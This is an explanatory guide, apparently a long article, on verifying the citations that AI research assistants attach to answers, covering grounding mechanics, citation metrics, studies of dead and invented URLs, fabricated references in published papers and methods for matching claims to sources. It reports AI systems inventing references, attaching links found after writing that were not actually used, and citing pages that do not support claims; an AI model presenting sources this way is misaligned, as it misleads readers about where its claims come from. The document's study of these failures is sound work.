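# Checking whether the citations of AI research assistants trace back to the original source

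## What a citation in an AI answer asserts, and how it gets there

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece from patterns learned in training. Many of them now search the web before they answer and attach links to what they write. A research agent, which vendors often call "deep research", searches over many steps and returns a whole report with citations. A link does not guarantee that the AI consulted the page or that the page supports the sentence, though readers will naturally assume both because the links resemble the footnotes of a scholarly article.

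A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. The cited source is the page or document the link or reference points to, and it supports the claim if its text alone establishes the claim. The originator is the person or body that first collected, calculated or stated the thing claimed. A relay page repeats an originator's finding or figure, with or without credit. For example, a footnote that leads to a newspaper's account of the census, rather than to the census table itself, cites a relay page instead of the originator.

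### From question to cited answer

Google describes the process in its Gemini developer documentation. The model assesses whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more queries, which the search engine runs. The model then processes the results and writes an answer, and the software returns the text with annotations that each link part of it to a web address. In Google's example, the question "Who won the euro 2024?" becomes the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The answer has two sentences. The first (characters 0 to 56), on Spain's victory over England, links to Al Jazeera, and the second (characters 57 to 124), on Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA. Such a citation contains only two character positions, an address and a page title, so it doesn't identify the passage on the page that supports the sentence.

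Some systems do return a passage from the source, which helps but isn't always enough to check the claim. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for Claude's searches, each citation includes up to 150 characters of the cited text. The documentation's sample answer gives Claude Shannon's birth as April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, with a link to Wikipedia. The extract beneath it includes the date but ends partway through a list of Shannon's professions, before any mention of Petoskey, so a reader has to open the article to check the birthplace.

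After the search and before the writing, the system cuts pages into passages, and often only some of the material reaches the model. Readers do not see this step. Anthropic's *Citations*, which documents a feature for files that a user supplies, explains that the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and that a sentence is the smallest unit the model can cite. The model writes its citations in a fixed format along with the answer, and the software converts them into quoted text and a location in the file. For web searches, newer versions of Claude's tool let the model write code that filters the results before it reads them, and OpenAI lets developers set how much search material the model receives. Selecting material saves money and keeps out irrelevant text, but a qualification outside the selected passages never reaches the model.

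A research agent runs the same loop many times. OpenAI's documentation lists three actions: searching, opening a page and finding text within a page. A reasoning model can refine its searches as it reads. The search log is the record of the pages retrieved. OpenAI gives developers a "sources" field that lists every URL the model consulted, and notes that this list is often longer than the list of inline citations. The links in an answer are therefore a selection from what the system retrieved.

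### Links written during the answer, links added later, and references from memory

In standard retrieval-augmented generation, a system gives the model retrieved text and instructs it to answer from that text. This does not inherently produce references, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Designers have to add a mechanism for references, and they can add it at different points in the process.

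A model can write each link together with its sentence, choosing the source based on the answer so far and whatever passages it has. Alternatively, the model can draft the answer first, and a second pass can then look for a page to fit each statement. Larger systems may use a separate component for citations. A diagram in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* shows a lead agent with one kind of sub-agent for searching and another for citations.

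Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citations written during generation with citations added afterwards on four datasets. Two annotators from a university library judged 100 items for each method and dataset. Every claim had proper backing in 78% of answers when the system added citations afterwards, and in 69% when it wrote them during generation. Citations that were fabricated or lay outside the reference collection appeared in 37% and 41% of cases, respectively. These figures are weak evidence about current assistants, since nearly all the methods ran on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the averages include methods with no retrieval at all. Retrieval mattered more than timing. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, it raised the citation score of the generation-time approach from 27% to 77%. Saxena and colleagues recommend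 adding citations afterwards for high-stakes work. But they did not measure whether citations were faithful, meaning that the model actually used the cited source for the claim, and adding a citation afterwards because it fits puts exactly that in doubt.

A model can also produce a reference from memory, without opening a page. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or basic science. If a user asks for sources for a direct answer and the system still does not search, the model can only reconstruct them from training. The resulting reference may be correct, or it may be fabricated and point to a work or web address that never existed. Tracing such an answer back to the training text is hard. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and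 colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods and finds that those applied to a finished model identify only probable sources, while firm identification requires markers embedded in the data beforehand.

An AI assistant that runs a search may still write partly from memory. In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), the computer scientist Nelson Liu observed that it was unclear how often such systems rely on what they retrieved and how often they generate their own content. A single paragraph can mix retrieved and generated content, with links throughout.

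### Six questions to put to a citation

A checker can take the possible failures in order:

1. Does the source exist? The address may be dead, or the work may never have been written.
2. Is it the work named? A live link can open a different article from the one whose title, author or date the answer gives.
3. Does it support the claim? The page may be on the right subject and still not establish the statement.
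4. Is it the originator? The page may only repeat what someone else found.
5. Does the figure match what the originator published? The comparison covers the digits, and also the unit, the population and the vintage, meaning the dated release of a statistic that later revisions may change.
6. Did the model use it?

In this invented example, a user asks how common remote work is in small companies. The assistant answers that 62% of small firms let staff work from home, and links to a blog post. The blogger took the figure from a news story, and the reporter took it from a trade association's survey.

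The link opens, so the source exists. The page's title and author match those in the answer, so it is the work named. Its third paragraph contains the same sentence as the answer, including the 62% figure, so it supports the claim. Many checkers would stop there, with some reason, because this is what people usually expect of a citation.

The blogger, however, did not survey anyone. The originator is the trade association, and the blog post and the news story are both relay pages. In the association's report, 62% is the share among small firms *that have office staff*, and the share among all small firms is 41%. The reporter left out the condition and the blogger copied the reporter, so the claim does not match the report even though the number 62% appears there. The search log shows that the assistant had opened only the news story when it wrote the sentence, and that it found the blog post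 later by searching for pages that resembled the sentence. The citation is therefore unfaithful, even though it supports the claim.

That last failure matters to someone who has to repair the assistant, because the error entered through the news story and would remain if they removed the blog from the search results. Someone who only wants to know how many small firms allow remote work can ignore the failure once they have the survey open.

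### Citation recall and citation precision

To judge an entire answer, researchers need to count. The usual measures come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, and both concern support:

*Citation recall* = claims that their citations, taken together, fully support ÷ all claims that need a citation

*Citation precision* = (T_fs + T_ps) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their claim. T_ps is the number that support only part of their claim. These count only if the claim's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence on the health benefits of cycling, where one source covers cardiovascular health and another covers cholesterol. A system should not lose marks for combining such partial sources.

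They hold that every statement about the external world needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Only sentences such as remarks about the system itself or questions to the user are exempt. In their audit they scored whole sentences, which is coarser than scoring claims, because one sentence can contain several claims.

A toy answer with five claims and six citations shows the arithmetic:

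| Claim | Citations | What the sources contain | Claim fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | Half of the claim each; all of it together | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | C | All of the claim | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | D, E | D: all of the claim; E: nothing relevant | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | F | Part of the claim | No | 0 |
| 5 | none | – | No | 0 |

Three of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Citations C and D fully support their claims, and A and B qualify as useful parts, so citation precision is (2 + 2)/6, or about 67%. Source F raises neither measure because claim 4 remains partly unsupported. Each measure can reveal problems the other misses. For example, a system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Liu and colleagues also combine the two measures into a harmonic mean, citation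 F1, which is 63% here.

When they applied the measures to four search products in early 2023, with 1,450 queries for each, average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. Those systems are no longer current, but the definitions are still in use, as are competing definitions under the same names. Saxena and colleagues define citation recall as the share of the correct citations in an answer key that a system produces, so two papers' recall figures may measure different things.

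The remote-work citation would score 100% on both of Liu and colleagues' measures, because the blog post fully supports the sentence and neither measure accounts for where the blogger got the number.

### Verification, credit and provenance

Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, distinguishes three functions of a citation. Verification lets readers check a claim, credit acknowledges the people whose work it rests on, and provenance traces where the information came from. Silvello argues that research on citation by language models deals almost entirely with verification and with text documents, and neglects data. In the remote-work example, a reader can verify that the blog post contains the sentence, but the credit goes to the blogger instead of the association that ran the survey, and the citation is two steps away from the original source.

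Data is harder to cite. A proper reference to a dataset gives its creator, title, version, persistent identifier and means of access, and some of these are often missing. If a model used only certain rows of a table, the citation should specify those rows, and if the database changes over time, it should also identify the state of the data the model used. Silvello knows of no current LLM-based system that can cite a subset in this way. He also conjectures that the problem reinforces itself, because authors rarely cite data properly, so training data contains few good examples and models fall back on informal references or none.

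Silvello presents an argument and a research programme but does not measure how often credit or provenance fails. The standard definitions of citation recall and citation precision support his argument, because neither score changes when an answer cites a page that relays a claim instead of the original source.

### Why links alone do not protect readers

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what readers do with citations. The researchers recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and asked each to put ten of their own questions to a chatbot. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Each answer came with no citations, one or five, shown as small numerals that revealed a web address when the participant moved the mouse pointer over them. Some participants saw "valid" citations, and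 others saw random ones drawn from the questions of earlier participants. After each answer, participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10.

Even the valid citations pointed to sources ChatGPT had not used. The researchers sent its finished answer to a Google search and attached the top results.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression that controlled for age, education, politics and other traits, citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but trust was 0.268 points lower when the citations were random. Answers with random citations were therefore still trusted about 0.13 points more than answers with none.

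That margin is small, and the results probably look more certain than they are, because the published regression commands treat all 3,040 ratings as independent even though each participant gave about ten. The finding that citations in general raise trust is better supported than the finding about random citations.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%), and a check meant only hovering over a numeral to see the address. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. When they checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, statistically no different from answers without citations, so even this brief check was enough to remove the trust that citations added. Their ratings of the chatbot's next answers did not fall, however.

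*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) supports the main point with a larger experiment, a preregistered trial in which 4,927 participants representative of US adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine queries, on topics such as gun control and adult vaccination. Reference links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken, invalid or hallucinated links did so as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues did find a penalty for random links, perhaps because a link taken from an unrelated question looks out of place, while an invented one can look plausible.

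Evidence from sites where people choose between competing answers is more mixed. In *Search Arena* (2025), citations that supported their claims and citations that were irrelevant to them were associated with almost the same gain in user preference (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), and citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of answers to research questions preferred fewer citations and rated an answer lower when its inline citations did not match its reference list. Some readers therefore do distinguish between good and bad citations, at least on scholarly questions. But readers can see a mismatch with the reference list in the answer itself,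 whereas they would have had to open the survey in the remote-work example to notice that office staff were missing.

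## Checking that the source exists and is the work named

A checker can usually tell whether a source exists and is the work named in the answer without reading it. The checker opens the link, looks for an archived copy if the link fails, finds the title in a registry of publications, compares the details field by field, and looks for a retraction notice. Most mistakes come from stopping too early, because the page may be real even if its link fails, and a working link may open a different paper.

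### When a link does not open

A web server returns code 404 when it has no page at the requested address. It returns 403 when it refuses the request and 429 when it has received too many, and many sites respond to automated visitors with these two codes. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used a real browser to reopen 600 addresses that their software had been unable to classify. Only 0.3% of the 383 addresses that had returned 403 were dead, and only 0.9% of the 110 that had returned 429. By contrast, 47.7% of the 65 addresses where the connection had failed were dead. Anyone who checks links with a script should retry refused pages by hand, especially those of academic publishers, where most refusals occurred.

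After a 404, the next place to look is a web archive such as the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of pages. If it holds a copy, the page was real and has since moved or disappeared, and the checker can read the copy instead. If it holds none, the address probably never existed. Rao and colleagues turn this into a definition:

*Invented addresses* = addresses that do not open − addresses that do not open but have an archived copy

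| Result | Archived copy? | What it probably means | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page opens | – | The address exists | Compare title, author and date |
| 404, not found | Yes | A real page that has gone | Read the archived copy |
| 404, not found | No | An invented address | Search for the title |
| 403 or 429, refused | – | A live page that blocks software | Open it in a browser |
| Connection failure | – | Undecided | Try again later, then the archive |

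Searching for the title matters because an assistant can cite a real work with an invented address. For example, it may name a real government report but give a made-up URL on the ministry's website. The link doesn't work, but the reference can be corrected.

### How often assistants give dead or invented addresses

Rao and colleagues applied this test to answers that ten models and research agents had given to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy either. Six of the ten show the range:

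| System | Addresses | Did not open | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The gap between the last two columns helps to show why the addresses failed. When GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o gave an address that did not open, the archive had never held a copy, which is consistent with the model writing addresses from memory. About 65% of the dead addresses from OpenAI's research agent had once been real, which suggests that the agent retrieved pages from an outdated index. The remedy for the first problem is a system that can cite only addresses it has visited, and the remedy for the second is a fresher index.

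Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its addresses than six of the eight search models did.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented addresses as lower bounds, which is doubtful because some errors raise the rates. A real page that the archive never stored counts as invented. The main count also treated connection failures as dead, though about half of those in the browser check worked. Other errors lower the rates, since an invented address passes as live on sites that return a normal-looking page for any address.

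A second test covered newer models, with 2,177 expert questions in 32 fields. Of the web addresses from GPT-5.1, 8.5% did not open, compared with 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Rao and colleagues took these addresses from the search records that the vendors' software returns, not from the text of the answers, so the figures describe the pages the search tools offered as much as the links a reader would see. All the models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier.

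The same researchers built a tool, urlhealth, that sorts addresses roughly as described above, and let three models call it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead addresses in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mainly because of paywalls and blocks. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds. Since urlhealth tests only whether a page opens, any live page passes, whatever it is about.

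### Matching the title, the authors and the identifier

The checker can quickly confirm that an ordinary web page is the work named by comparing its title, author and date with those in the answer. Scholarly works need to be checked against a registry. Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that the publisher registers together with the title, authors, journal and year. Crossref is the largest registry for scholarly publications, and PubMed gives biomedical articles their own number, the PMID. The checker should look up the identifier and then search separately for the title, because the identifier and title in a citation can belong to different works.

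When a model makes up a reference, the DOI it supplies often opens a real article on an unrelated subject. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders and found that 35 of its 176 references (19.9%) were fabricated. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35. Twelve of these did not work, but 21 opened unrelated articles, so someone who checked only whether the link worked would have accepted most of them. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% to 29% for the less familiar binge eating and body dysmorphic disorders. Earlier models did worse overall. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, reviewed six studies and put the fabricated share at 51% of 732 references.

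Every field of a reference needs checking because invented references can contain real details. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference where three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had flagged the references by machine and confirmed them by hand. According to the summary by Rao and colleagues, 66% were total fabrications, 27% had some details corrupted, and 4% involved a hijacked identifier. A familiar surname or a real journal therefore doesn't show that the article exists.

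People make reference errors too, so a wrong page number should not lead to an accusation of fabrication. The checker can start with the title. If a work with that title exists and the authors broadly match, the checker can correct the other fields and continue. If a search of several databases finds no work with that title, the reference is probably fabricated, though old books, local reports and works in other languages may be missing from all of them.

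Google Scholar is a good place to search for a title, but an entry there does not prove that the work exists, because Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' reference lists. If an author copies an invented reference from an assistant into a paper and posts the paper online, the reference can get its own entry, which the next person to search for it will find. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that the number of such entries matching no real publication is growing and has risen steeply since 2024. An entry should count as evidence only if it leads to the work itself, at a publisher, a repository or a library. Citations of the same title in several papers are weak evidence, because the papers may have copied it from one another.

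Software can do the first pass. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references that had already been checked by hand. Of these, 33 had problems, ranging from wrong authors to works nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
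| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker is more reliable when it passes a reference than when it flags one. Of the 36 references it passed, 35 were sound, but more than half of its flags were wrong. A much larger share would be wrong in an ordinary reference list, where problems are rarer. With 10 bad references among 1,000, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct flags and 500 false ones. The false flags came from badly extracted text, incomplete records and gaps in the databases, so a person has to look up each reference the tool flags.

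### A working link to the wrong paper

When a research agent can search a scholarly database directly, invented identifiers become rare and mismatches become the more common error. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three models that anyone can download and run, as they worked on unsolved biomedical questions with ten search tools, including PubMed. Only about 35 identifiers (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary refusals by the databases as missing records, the same mistake that can happen with 403 and 429 codes.

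All 4,649 citations in the second stage of the audit led to a real record, but 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim. In one answer, a model gave the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 as about 91% and attached a PMID. That PMID belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the answer named the correct trial. A reader who compared the trial's name with the title of the linked article would have caught the error, and could have found the right paper by searching for the trial.

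Jeong calls all these cases "wrong-paper" citations. A language model judged from each paper's title and abstract whether it supported the claim, so the label would also cover a citation that leads to the intended paper if that paper doesn't support the claim. The share that would fail a title comparison is unknown and presumably smaller.

The 15.9% also depends on the judge, which was GLM-5.1, one of the three models under audit. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same citations, the rate was 10.6%. Non-experts who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the model judges did. Both judges ranked the models in the same order. With GLM-5.1 as judge, the rates were 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, 20.2% for Qwen3.6, and 56.7% for GLM-5.1 itself, the last based on only 97 citations. Jeong also tested commercial systems on the questions but did not audit their citations, so the rate for the assistants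 most people use may be quite different.

The biomedical agents' low rate of invented references does not hold in every field. Jeong contrasts it with mathematical writing by models, where another group found that about 54% of references were fabricated. A plausible reason for the difference is that the biomedical agents mostly copied identifiers from search results. GLM-5.1 invented the most, mainly clinical-trial numbers that it gave "based on training knowledge".

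### Retracted articles

A retracted article can pass all the earlier checks because it exists, its details match, and it may well support the claim. To find out whether an article has been retracted, the checker should open the publisher's current page, since a PDF saved before the retraction won't include the notice. The checker should also search for the title in PubMed or in the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes. The retraction notice usually gives the reason and may lead to a corrected version.

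Asking the assistant whether a paper has been retracted is not a substitute for checking. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. For each article, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles, followed by Claude with 7, Gemini with 6 and Perplexity with 5. Three tools built for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any article, possibly because they rely on databases that are slow to add new retractions.

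Under the strict scoring, one wrong answer in five was enough to fail an article. The more relevant result for someone reading a cited answer is how often a tool mentioned a retracted article in an overview without a warning, which ranged from 2 of the 15 articles (Microsoft Copilot) to 8 (SciSpace). These counts may understate the problem, because a tool that failed to find an article got credit for leaving it out. The sample is small and the versions are old, but the check is quick enough that there is no good reason to skip it.

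### What gets into published papers

Several groups have run the existence check over whole collections of published papers. The rates they found are much lower than those above, but they do not show how often AI answers are wrong. Authors, and often reviewers and editors, had the chance to correct these papers, and many of the references never came from an assistant.

The most careful large audit appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the method. For each of the 97.1 million references with a DOI or PMID, the software compared the record under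 that identifier with what the paper claimed to cite. After filtering out false alarms, it searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a title found under a different identifier as a reference error and a title found in none of the four as fabricated. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the group also used AI to set aside formatting differences such as abbreviated titles. The system's precision was 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven was wrong.

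Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 references checked. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate had climbed to one in 458 by 2025, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two, but 18 of the 30 references in a 2025 article on urinary surgery were fabricated, each on the article's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. The group does not blame AI for every case, since paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and deliberate fraud also produce fabricated references. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, a statement from the University of Eastern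 Finland, a co-author's institution.

Zhao and colleagues estimated a much larger number, 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, across PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. News reports can make this estimate sound like a count. The researchers extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then in Google Scholar. Some titles always fail to match because the software misreads them or no database lists the work. The share of unmatched titles held steady until late 2022, just before ChatGPT became widely used, so the researchers treat that share as ordinary error and attribute the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. The annual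 total assumes that the trend continued to December.

This kind of subtraction cannot identify which references are invented, and it works only if ordinary failures stayed constant. If authors had begun to cite more obscure material after 2022, the excess would have grown without any invention. Zhao and colleagues support their reading with evidence that the excess is larger in papers whose abstracts show signs of AI-assisted writing, and in fields where such writing is common. Their method could also miss some invented references, because it accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it.

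For PubMed Central, which both audits cover, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit left out about 28 million references without an identifier. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it may well lack one. The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate as a rough guide to scale.

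Neither preprint moderators nor journals stop most of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

Smaller audits, in which people examined each suspect reference, are easier to trust case by case. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, manually checked 464 suspect references and found 30 that were verifiably invented. The reviewers were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may also be invented. In the proceedings of the field's main conference, the number of verifiably invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented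 references in 20 papers (0.28%) from leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 (2.59%) in 2025. The methods differ considerably, but every audit that compares years found a rise.

### The KPMG report

AI research assistants may well cite consultants' reports, which are not peer reviewed. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* later examined it. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after several organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*).

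Most of the report's citations had a real source behind them. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI* quotes GPTZero's breakdown of all 45. Five pointed accurately to a real source, 28 referred to a real source but paraphrased its title or gave false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to classify. A checker who searched only for the exact titles might have dismissed those 28 as fabricated. Searching for the distinctive words of each title and then comparing the other fields would have been more likely to find the real document.

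The worst errors were in the case studies, where KPMG's report made false claims about AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* says that the *Financial Times* verified the errors and that all four organisations disputed the claims. The newspaper's confirmation is valuable because GPTZero has a commercial interest in such discoveries. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* recounts that EY Canada had recalled a report a month earlier in which, by one investigation, up to 60% of the references were invented. But correcting KPMG's reference list would not have exposed the false case studies, since a report can correctly cite a real document about UBS for a statement that the document does not contain.

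## Testing whether the cited page supports the claim

A checker has to read the source to find out whether it contains the statement attributed to it. The checker splits the answer into claims, decides which citation belongs to which claim, finds the relevant passage, and judges whether the passage supports the claim.

### Splitting a sentence into claims

In this invented example, an assistant writes one sentence with a link at the end: "The city library abolished overdue fines in 2021, which raised the number of books returned by 30%, and most libraries in the state have since followed." The sentence contains three claims:

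1. The city library abolished overdue fines in 2021.
2. Abolishing the fines raised the number of books returned to the library by 30%.
3. Most libraries in the state have abolished overdue fines since then.

Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the checker replaces words such as "which" and "followed" with what they stand for. The second claim needs the most care, because writing only "Returns rose by 30%" would leave out the claim that the new policy caused the rise, and nobody would test it.

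Some researchers avoid this risk by judging whole sentences. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking for research agents' reports, gives a sentence the worst verdict that any of its parts receives, so long sentences fail more often. If each of three claims independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a sentence containing all three has a 73% chance of being fully supported. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim. The judge is told to check each factual proposition in a sentence separately.

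Researchers also disagree about which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues wanted one for every statement about the external world. The instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another training method, exempt transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims that already have citations. Exempting summaries is risky because an answer can easily go further than its sources when it draws a conclusion from them, so a checker should treat conclusions as claims.

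### Deciding which citation belongs to which claim

A link at the end of a sentence normally covers that sentence. Many checkers assume that it also covers the unlinked sentences before it, back to the previous link. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) call this backward attribution in *Cited but Not Verified* and build it into their software because language models often give one reference for several related claims.

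How much the rule matters depends on where a model puts its citations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told them to follow every claim with a quotation from the source. The share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a citation was 49.6% when a citation counted only for the nearest claim, but 86.3% when it could reach back over five claims, because this model tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. For Claude Opus 5, which cited a source for almost every sentence, the share rose only from 98.0% to 98.3%.

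The rule fails when the writer follows a different convention. Alverno College's *Referencing a Source Multiple Times in a Paragraph* (2020) quotes the American Psychological Association's advice to cite a source in the first sentence where it is relevant, and not to repeat the citation while the source stays the same. Suppose an assistant follows this advice. The first sentence of its paragraph cites page A, the next two continue with A's findings, and the fourth cites page B. Under backward attribution, the checker tests the second and third sentences against page B, and both fail although page A supports them.

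The rule can also hide a missing citation. If a model writes one sentence from memory and takes the next from page B, the checker tests both against B and records a wrong citation for the first sentence, although it had none. A reader who doesn't open the link will assume that B covers both. To prevent such misunderstandings, Evidence Explained's *Placement of Reference Numbers amid Text* (2014) advises writers to place notes so that readers can tell what comes from the source and what the writer has added.

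When a sentence ends with several links in a row, a checker should read all the linked pages before giving a verdict. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), models that gave a sentence more than one citation grouped them at the end about 80% of the time. In all 71 cases, the human annotators applied every citation in the group to every fact in the sentence.

In everyday use, the link nearest a claim often doesn't support it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests through the vendors' developer interfaces. The citation immediately after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Other claims were supported by a different link in the same answer, and for three of the platforms another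 14% to 53% were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. If the nearest link doesn't support the claim, the checker should therefore try the link before the claim and then the others in the answer. If one of those supports it, the assistant misplaced the citation, which is a smaller fault than having no source.

### Finding the passage

The quickest way to find the evidence on a long page is to search for a number, name or unusual word from the claim. A failed search does not show that the evidence is missing, since the assistant may have reworded it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tells its annotators to try paraphrases of the key terms too. For the library example, that means searching for "late fees" as well as "overdue fines", and for "30 percent" and "nearly a third" as well as "30%".

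Once the checker has found the passage, they should also read the surrounding paragraph and any heading, caption or note that sets the conditions. Wang (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, found that models attribute claims best when they cite whole paragraphs. Forcing them to cite single sentences lowered attribution quality by a median of 40%, apparently because a sentence's meaning often depends on the sentences around it.

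A quotation under an answer has the same weakness, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much it leaves out. They first judged each claim against its quotations alone. Where a quotation had left out part of the evidence, they then had a model search for the rest in the guideline sections that the assistant had read. All figures are shares of the model's claims:

| Model | Has a word-for-word quotation | Quotation fully supports it | Fully supported after the further search |
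|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
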